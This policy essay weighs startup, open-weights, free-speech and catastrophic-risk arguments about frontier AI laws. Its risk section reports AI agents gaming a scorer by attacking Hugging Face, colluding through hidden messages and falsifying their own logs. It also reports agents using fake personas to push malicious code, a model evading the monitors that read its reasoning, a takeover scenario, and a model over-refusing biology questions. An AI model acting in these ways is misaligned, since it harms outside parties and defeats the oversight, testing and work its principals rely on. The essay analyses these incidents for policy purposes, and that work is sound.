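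A compute threshold would exempt most small developers. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that small specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and a law based on that reasoning would cover some of these developers, particularly in biology. They therefore have good reason to prefer the crude compute test to the finer, risk-based approach he seemed to want. A few startups raise hundreds of millions of dollars to train models near the frontier. They may well cross a threshold, but they can afford a compliance department, so the argument about fixed compliance costs is weaker for them.

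SB 1047 would not have covered most companies that fine-tune open models, because they would have spent less than its $10 million threshold. But these companies depend on large developers to publish models worth fine-tuning. Exempting small companies can't guarantee that large developers, which the law would still cover, will keep publishing them.

Many more companies only build products on top of a model. One is Replit, which sells tools for making software (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). A frontier law affects such a company by changing which models it can get from its suppliers and at what price, but doesn't normally require it to change its product. A law about how models are used might, since Replit is the company that offers the product to customers.

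a16z's example of engineers pulled away to comply with a state law involves a law about products, so it provides little evidence about the burden of frontier laws. And if legislators interpreted "regulate use" as a call for detailed rules for every application, the smallest companies could bear the heaviest burden. The firm's principle avoids this problem only if it means punishing harm after it occurs, as Perault presents it.

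Companies that depend on other people's models organised publicly in July 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. A White House official called the reports baseless. On 22 July a new group, the Little Tech Association, sent letters to the president and other officials on behalf of nearly 200 startups, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. AI Central's *Cui Bono* puts the number at 179. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* described the letters as the startup community's first coordinated effort on the issue.

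The association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". Suhail Doshi, a founder and member, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to pay Anthropic. He may be right that many startups rely on cheap Chinese models, but some could presumably switch to other open models, at a cost. The Next Web reports no figures to support his forecast. The letters also concern a ban on a product these companies use, not safety duties on the companies that train frontier models.

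### The open-weights letter

The most prominent recent case for open models is an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose first signatories were 25 companies and groups. They compare open weights to open-source software, which anyone can study and modify and which now supports most of the internet.

Supporters of open models argue on economic grounds that a university or a small manufacturer can adapt an advanced model that someone else paid to train, rather than paying frontier prices for every task. Much routine work doesn't need the best model. There is some sign that founders value this. In Newcomer's *Introducing Emergent*, a November 2026 list of 29 promising young companies, open source came up repeatedly as a way to save money or run queries on phones and laptops.

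The developer of a closed model largely controls its price. Open weights also allow any company with suitable chips to offer the same model, so hosts compete on price and service, and closed developers have to justify charging more. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the field would welcome it. But this competition depends on a developer spending heavily to train a model and then giving it away. The signatories want policymakers to help by giving startups and researchers more access to computing power and by investing in shared datasets and tools.

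A third benefit of open models is control. A customer who uses a closed model usually sends data to someone else's servers and depends on the developer to keep offering the model on acceptable terms. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient records on its own machines and use the same model for as long as it likes. Losing access is a realistic worry. In June 2026, Forlini reports, the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. Such an order can't erase copies of an open model that customers already hold.

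The signatories of Nvidia's letter also argue that open models have safety advantages. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, they say, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also consider it dangerous to rely on a few closed systems, because each becomes a single point of failure. If most hospitals used the same model, for example, one theft or hidden flaw could affect all of them. Finally, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, has used an open model to defend itself.

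The comparison with software supports only part of this argument. Researchers with the weights can run experiments that a closed developer might not allow. But programmers can usually trace a bug in open-source software to particular lines of code, and users install the fix because they want it. Nobody can read billions of weights in that way, and a person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to install a safer version. The point about single points of failure is stronger, although several independent closed models would also reduce that risk.

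The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They take no position on mandatory testing before release, so a company could sign the letter and still support compulsory tests for the most powerful models, open or closed. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique, but accept targeted action against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. TechRadar found the letter vague enough to read in several ways. Shepard (2026) noted that it doesn't mention China or Moonshot, the Chinese company whose Kimi K3 model had prompted the talk of a ban.

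### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, along with Mistral and several smaller model developers. Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed, as did a16z, Y Combinator and a group they both back, the American Innovators Network.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the letter's first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, according to Lichtenberg (2026), but OpenAI signed within days. The longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) passed 270 by 3 August and stood at 273 in September, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX.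 The number of independent companies is slightly smaller, because Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat. Apple and Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei disputed some of the letter's security claims.

Forlini thought some of the concern was probably genuine, but that everyone weighing in had a business interest in preventing a ban. More open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on Nvidia less. Replit gets cheaper models that it can customise. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and may fear officials deciding which models it can sell. Palantir is building custom open-weight models for government agencies with Nvidia, according to AI Central, while Palantir's chief executive attacks the prices that closed labs charge. Tech Policy Press had earlier made a similar complaint that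 the Little Tech Agenda served a16z's investment portfolio.

An argument from someone with a stake in the outcome may still be sound, and the other side has a stake too. AI Central points out that Anthropic's preferred measures, tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, protect the money a closed developer spends on training. Ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who know how these models work. Interests matter most when a claim has to be taken on trust, as with Doshi's prediction or a developer's account of its own safety, and much less when outsiders can test it, as with whether public weights lower prices or whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing such a general letter, so their signatures may not be much more persuasive than Nvidia's, even though both companies sell closed models.

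## The case that safety rules become censorship

Free-speech critics see an AI model as something people increasingly read and learn through, whereas startup advocates mostly treat it as a product. The critics fear that officials who control a model's release will end up controlling its answers. They took this fear from an earlier dispute over social media, so their case depends a good deal on how similar the two situations are.

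### From social media to AI

During the Covid-19 pandemic, US officials pressed the big platforms to do more content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, hide or refuse. Critics called this jawboning, meaning informal pressure on a company to do what the government has not ordered, or could not order, by law. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a months-long campaign to coerce Facebook, Google and Amazon into censoring books, videos and posts. According to the committee, which had a Republican majority, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in response by the end of 2021. The timing alone doesn't show whether officials coerced the companies or persuaded them.

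Marc Andreessen extended the dispute over content moderation to AI policy in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023. He conceded that every country bans some content and that any platform will have some restrictions, but he called the slippery slope "an inevitability". Once a system exists for restricting even terrible content, he argued, government agencies and activists demand that it cover more and more. He thought the same people were now making the same demands about hate speech and misinformation under the name of "AI alignment". He considered the stakes higher this time because AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

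He gave no example of anyone censoring an AI model, and he used "alignment" in an unusual way. Researchers generally use the word for the problem of making a system do what its developers intend, which includes not turning against them. But the confusion has some technical basis, because developers use similar training to make a model refuse to help make a nerve agent and to make it speak carefully about an election.

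The Marc Andreessen essay that did much to start the censorship argument discusses misuse separately from speech, so it doesn't treat every limit on help with weapons as censorship. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reprinted a passage in which he agreed that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. His objection to a ban was practical. He argued that AI is "math and code", which a state can't lock away like plutonium.

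In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's staff applied the argument to AI in a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, also wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. He asked for all their communications with the administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Such records would be better evidence than anything in Andreessen's essay, but the request for them shows only what the committee suspected.

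Vice President JD Vance made this case at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for policing "so-called misinformation". He also linked the speech argument to the one about startups, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit from it.

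Vance's example of bias was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. The developers' own choices produced those pictures; no frontier safety law required them. Yet Vance turned to the government for a remedy, saying the administration would "ensure" that American systems were free of bias. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, pointed out that this fits poorly with a call for limited regulation, and called perfectly neutral AI a "shibboleth". An administration that guarantees neutrality has to decide what counts as neutral, which is uncomfortably close to the power Vance was warning about. President Trump's later order against "woke AI" has the same problem.

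By 2026 free-speech lawyers were making the case in more general terms. That January, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) introduced a panel by claiming that once government acquires lasting power over speech, "that power only ever expands". One panellist was Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who warns that talk of "responsible AI" often leads to permanent regulatory control. Another was Matt Perault of a16z, so the startup and free-speech arguments again shared a spokesman.

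### Three kinds of control

The debate runs together three powers that differ in what they restrict and in how anyone could check their use.

| Kind of control | What it restricts | Example from the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing users' posts | A person's own words on a public platform | White House pressure on Facebook |
| Steering answers on contested matters | The facts and opinions a chatbot offers its users | Rules against "biased" or "woke" output |
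| Limiting help with weapons or intrusion | Working assistance with a dangerous task | A model's refusal to help make a nerve agent |

Steering a chatbot's answers is less visible than removing someone's post, because users may never learn what the model would otherwise have said. It is also hard to audit, because people who disagree about abortion will disagree about what a fair answer on abortion looks like. Limits on dangerous help are easier to check, because specialists can test whether a model's instructions would work, and chemists should mostly reach the same result whatever their politics.

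Some cases are hard to classify. A virologist and a terrorist may ask the same question, and a claim about where a pandemic began involves both biology and politics. But most cases fall clearly on one side. Vance drew part of the distinction himself when he said that stopping a predator from reaching a child online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion.

FIRE's most detailed objections concern what chatbots say. In an article republished by Blaze Media (2026), John Coleman, its legislative counsel for AI, attacks the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and AI companions. The bill would make users prove their age, make chatbots display government-written disclaimers, and outlaw chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of lawful speech, with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. Coleman argues that someone in an abusive relationship might not ask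 for advice if she has to identify herself first. This is a serious objection to the GUARD Act but has little bearing on a law on nerve agents. Coleman says the Constitution calls for measures that target illegal conduct without burdening the exchange of ideas, and a ban on helping somebody build a chemical weapon would fit that description fairly well.

### From dangerous requests to political answers

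Free-speech critics can accept all these distinctions and still object. They can argue that a government which starts by controlling help with weapons will go on to control political answers, roughly as follows:

1. To prevent catastrophes, a law gives officials, or evaluators they approve, a say over which models a company may release.
2. To satisfy them, the company builds filters, monitoring and trained refusals, which can work on any subject.
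3. Officials and activists stretch the idea of danger from weapons to misinformation and bias.
4. The company needs official goodwill for its next release, so it gives way to informal requests it could have fought in court.
5. Because a few companies answer most people's questions, a small change in their models affects what millions of people read.

How much power officials gain at the start depends on the law. A transparency law mostly gives them documents to read. Representative Gottheimer's bill would go much further by making the National Security Agency's recommendations largely binding. Someone worried about speech has more reason to oppose that bill, or at least to insist that it tightly define which recommendations are permitted.

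The filters and training that stop a model from discussing a nerve agent can also stop it from discussing a massacre. But developers already use these tools without any law requiring it, so a safety statute would add less to the risk of censorship than its critics suggest.

The critics' argument most needs evidence that the meaning of "danger" will widen. The Senate Commerce Committee offers the closest precedent in a document about CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Congress created CISA with wide bipartisan support to protect national security, and the committee says the Biden administration turned it into an "unaccountable censorship agency". It urges members of Congress to remember this when they consider new AI agencies. The language is partisan, but if the account is right, it describes the shift from security to speech that critics fear. But the US government has also restricted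 nuclear weapons designs for decades without obviously gaining control of political argument. This one case shows that the shift isn't inevitable, though it may still be a real risk.

*Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) applies the social media precedent to Amodei's plan for evaluators inside AI companies. Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against foreign internet regulators, compares the evaluators to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising initiative that disbanded in 2024. The House Judiciary Committee accused the alliance of working with regulators to pressure Twitter over its moderation. Byrne can't see why new organisations with deeper access would do better. His concern about the structure is reasonable, because a private group with privileged access can pressure a company in ways no court will review. But the alliance dealt with the content that appeared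 beside advertisements, whereas Amodei's evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. To support the comparison, Byrne would need a case in which a safety evaluator pushed a lab to change a political answer.

There is better evidence that AI companies have reason to give in to government pressure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company with little justification. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". Cato also notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the July hack while planning to pursue companies whose models show ideological bias, on the theory that this bias can deceive consumers. The FTC would then have both a safety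 case and a speech case against the same company, which might well make concessions in one case to get better treatment in the other.

This shows an opportunity for abuse, but Cato doesn't report that any official has used a safety power to change a model's answers about politics. Cato mainly objects to the lack of legal limits on the executive. It argues that the executive need not publish its reasons, meet a set threshold or offer an appeal, and that no statute confines it to the riskier uses of AI. A narrow statute requiring published reasons and judicial review would address much of this objection. Cato does not oppose safety guardrails, but says that guardrails against government abuse must be equally important.

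### What SB 53 covers

Supporters of frontier laws can answer part of the censorship argument by citing the statutes. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, is a good test because it is already in force. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), ties the law's main duties to a narrow definition of catastrophic risk, with the usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model doing one of three things, which resemble those in SB 1047: giving expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't mention misinformation, hate speech or bias.

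Like SB 1047, it leaves out risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If a model combined facts from fifty papers into working instructions, this exclusion probably wouldn't apply, because nobody had published the instructions in a similar form. A developer also can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

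SB 53 does not require developers to make their models refuse anything. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must also publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, so users can at least see some of the company's rules. Each year, the state's Department of Technology will review which models and developers the law should cover. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, and its review does not include the list of catastrophes, so adding misinformation to that list would take a new law.

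This is a strong reply to the claim that SB 53 is already a censorship law, but a weaker one to the fear of jawboning, because a narrow definition can't stop an official from making a threatening phone call. The law also gives companies a reason to be too cautious, since they can get into trouble for managing a catastrophic risk badly but not for refusing harmless questions. There is some sign of this in practice. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes how readily Anthropic's Claude Fable balked at biology questions, though it adds that the model has since become somewhat more graceful. Such caution hinders students and lawful science, but it isn't evidence that a company is steering political answers.

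### Open weights as a way around the censor

Some people value open weights because they don't trust companies or governments to use such powers well. Astral Codex Ten argues that only an open model can truly be the user's property, since a closed model comes with corporate guidelines and restrictions that the company can change. The post suggests that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A government could change a closed model's answers by persuading one company, but to change an open model it would have to reach everyone who had a copy.

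Byrne suggests, more as a provocation than a plan, that one could just as easily argue for making Anthropic publish its weights, as a sort of "Second Amendment for AI". Astral Codex Ten is neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last, but says their defenders deserve a chance. It also says that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral, while a few have proposed policies that would rule out open weights and present this as collateral damage. That is some evidence against a plan to control speech, but the lack of intent would not help people who lose access to open models.

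China makes the best open models, according to the same post, and some of them have the Chinese government's censorship built in. In January 2025 Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 refused about 85 percent of them. Promptfoo chose subjects likely to provoke refusals, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently. But the test does show that a model with published weights can still censor its answers because of choices made by its developer and the developer's government.

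Users can retrain an open model to remove Beijing's limits on political discussion. Within weeks of R1's release, the search company Perplexity had retrained it to answer many of the questions it refused, and published the result. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if the model had been closed. People can also compare models from different countries, asking an American one about Tiananmen Square and a Chinese one about American politics. However, slanted answers are harder to notice than outright refusals, so users may not know that anything needs correcting. Open models also let users remove the developer's limits on help with weapons.

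## How strong the evidence of catastrophic risk is

Limiting the help that models give with weapons is worthwhile only if that help would make a difference. None of the evidence so far comes from a catastrophe of the kind the statutes describe, so both sides argue from indirect evidence: tests of what models can do, accidents in which models did things nobody had asked for, and a large experiment with beginners in a biology laboratory. For a capable model to cause a catastrophe, someone has to use it to do harm or it has to go wrong on its own, and then the defences have to fail. Researchers know much more about what models can do than about these other conditions.

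### Attacks on test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

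A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts each, that gap could easily be luck. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a clearer sign of progress because no model had solved it before.

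The ranges are easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. This is a concern for small businesses, and perhaps for poorly protected hospitals, but it is far from showing that a model could take down a power grid.

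The pace of improvement may matter more than any single score. AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. But the estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so this set of tasks can barely measure the newest models. AISI says its trend line is neither a prediction nor a law.

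OpenAI has since claimed success against better-defended targets. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention;
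- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38 percent), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 challenges.

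A company has some reason to boast about its product's power, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its most advanced cyber skills, sacrifices that make its claim more believable. To go from breaking a browser to causing a catastrophe, an attacker would need to get past the model's refusals and OpenAI's other filters, choose a target where a break-in could kill people or do enormous damage, and avoid being stopped. Defenders can use the same skill, and OpenAI was reporting two of the flaws Astra found to the people who maintain the software. Of the three routes to catastrophe in most frontier laws, cyberattack has the best evidence of capability, but how often that capability would lead to mass harm is still largely a guess.

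### The July break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a large round of tests using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but within days hundreds of them were jointly attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

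The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

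The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the right answer for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on that check. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined.

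This makes the incident less sinister than a plot against humanity, but it is still worrying. The agents attacked an outside company just to pass a test, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned task. A future agent could do serious damage without being hostile to anyone.

OpenAI's failure to detect the attack sooner is just as relevant to regulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company took about a week to discover what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found the evidence against its own agents on 20 July.

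The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly looked at events between 7 and 13 July. They had to use AI tools to read the enormous transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. A few errors in the counts probably wouldn't change their main findings.

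### Agents that targeted real people

AISI had its own incident later that month. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

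Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the actions were connected and most came from a single long effort by one agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off, so no agent escaped confinement. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

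AISI found no resulting harm, but it adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert. The finding is less reassuring about a more persuasive agent than about this one.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were publicity stunts. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no model to sell, or of OpenAI, which would hardly seek publicity for missing its own cyberattack. The cases are also not isolated. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally, and a faked result is far less serious than a catastrophe.

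### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Models do very well on written tests about biology, and much of the fear about biological weapons comes from those results. The best test of whether that knowledge helps in practice was a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

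The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI made no significant difference to any single task either, though 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

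This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anyone into a weapon-maker in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

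The trial probably understates some dangers and overstates others. The participants were beginners, while a trained biologist might ask better questions and spot wrong answers. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But the participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped, and they never had to obtain materials, build a working facility or put all the steps together. An attacker would have to do all of this, probably in secret.

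Hong and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among other works, both for the concern that AI could spread dangerous biological skills and for the lack of research on whether success in written tests carries over to a laboratory. A survey can show that experts widely share the concern, but it can't substitute for trials that haven't been done.

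### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these results and still doubt that a catastrophe is close. Writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of doom make this argument carefully in a Breakthrough Journal essay. They say that the Hugging Face agents had learned to cheat because their training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, with its standard safeguards turned off. On this account, the agents used tricks that human hackers have used for decades and did not act from any will of their own.

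The essay adds that every high-profile incident happened in testing or training, and compares the tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to its limits. It reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards. It also argues that the idea of misalignment is incoherent, because people call a model misaligned both when it follows a terrible instruction and when it disobeys a sensible one.

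They are especially suspicious of precise-looking estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, often called p(doom). There are no past cases from which to calculate that chance, so the estimates are mostly somebody's judgement. They criticise a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there were too few usable warheads, yet found it plausible that an AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. They think that human extinction is the wrong standard and that new risks usually resemble old ones, so the useful remedies are more familiar than either side admits.

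This last point has good support. After its incident, AISI advised installing security updates, controlling access and checking outside code carefully. A similar remedy in biology would be to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

But much of this argument doesn't apply to the frontier laws. SB 53 and its successors cover mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, so supporting them doesn't require believing that AI threatens human extinction. Breakthrough Journal itself says that governments need to account for real risks from AI, including terrible damage by software with no will of its own, so someone could agree with the whole essay and still support a law on security testing.

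### Can better containment solve it?

OpenAI partly agrees with the sceptics. It says in *Path to Astra* that, based on tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible, and it raises the question of why those safeguards were off while the company tested some of its most capable models.

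The accidents happened in testing, which is less reassuring than it sounds because new models go through testing before release. The comparison with test flights weakens the sceptics' case, because aviation authorities regulate test flights too, and a prototype that crashes into someone else's building has still caused an accident. Poor containment may explain the break-in, but a law could address it. In August, Representative Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

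The bill's emergency power would probably have done little about the July break-in. As introduced, the bill would let the government pause a model that posed a "present or impending catastrophic risk", according to the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. The break-in was serious but not obviously catastrophic, and officials could hardly have stopped an attack that OpenAI itself hadn't noticed. A duty to monitor tests as they run would have been more useful.

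Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also need models that don't try to escape containment.

The evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such models. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests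 does not establish reliability elsewhere. The card also describes Astra as better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, draws a much darker conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents keeping a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company, weakening the systems meant to catch them, and drawing later models into the scheme. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of it and eventually of systems that governments depend on. In late August she thought agents would probably be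 capable of the first step within six months. She also worries that later agents may hide better, which could make this incident the last clear warning.

Readers of her essay fairly asked which physical means of taking power would be available so soon, and why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. Her 50 percent figure is an expert's impression of the event, not a measurement, and she says the views are personal. Her scenario also requires several more steps after the hidden copy, and any of them could fail. Still, she changed her mind after reading the evidence, which showed cooperation and concealment on a scale she hadn't expected. That is a good reason to study the first step closely, but it doesn't justify treating the last step as likely.

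### What a law would have to prevent

A legislature has to decide before these arguments are settled. It can help show what the legislature needs to know to calculate when a law would break even, which is when the reduction in the yearly probability of a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, equals the law's yearly cost. Suppose a law costs society $50 million a year. The figures below are illustrative and don't estimate any real law or risk. The last column assumes that the law prevents one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

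| Size of the harm | Cut in yearly probability needed | Yearly risk needed without the law |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | 50 percent |
| $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points | 0.5 percent |
| $10 trillion | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.005 percent |

The smallest catastrophes covered by frontier AI laws do little to justify them. If we value each life at $10 million, an event that kills 50 people costs $500 million, and a law would have to cut its yearly probability by 10 percentage points to produce an expected benefit of $50 million a year. The case for these laws therefore rests mostly on disasters far above the statutory minimum, such as a pandemic or an attack that shuts down essential services for weeks.

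The parties mainly disagree about which numbers to use. Cotra would use a large harm and a substantial probability. A sceptic might accept that a $100 billion cyberattack is possible but doubt that AI makes it much more likely, or that a law would stop it. Startup advocates would say the $50 million cost is too low because it leaves out lost competition and open models that nobody releases. If the real cost were $1 billion a year, the law would have to cut the annual chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point to break even. Free-speech critics may object to measuring the cost in money at all.

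The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't establish how large the risk is. Four years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a constant yearly risk as high as about 53 percent. Ruling out a constant yearly risk of 0.5 percent at the same level would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. These figures assume that the risk stays the same, but models improve every few months, which makes the past an even weaker guide.

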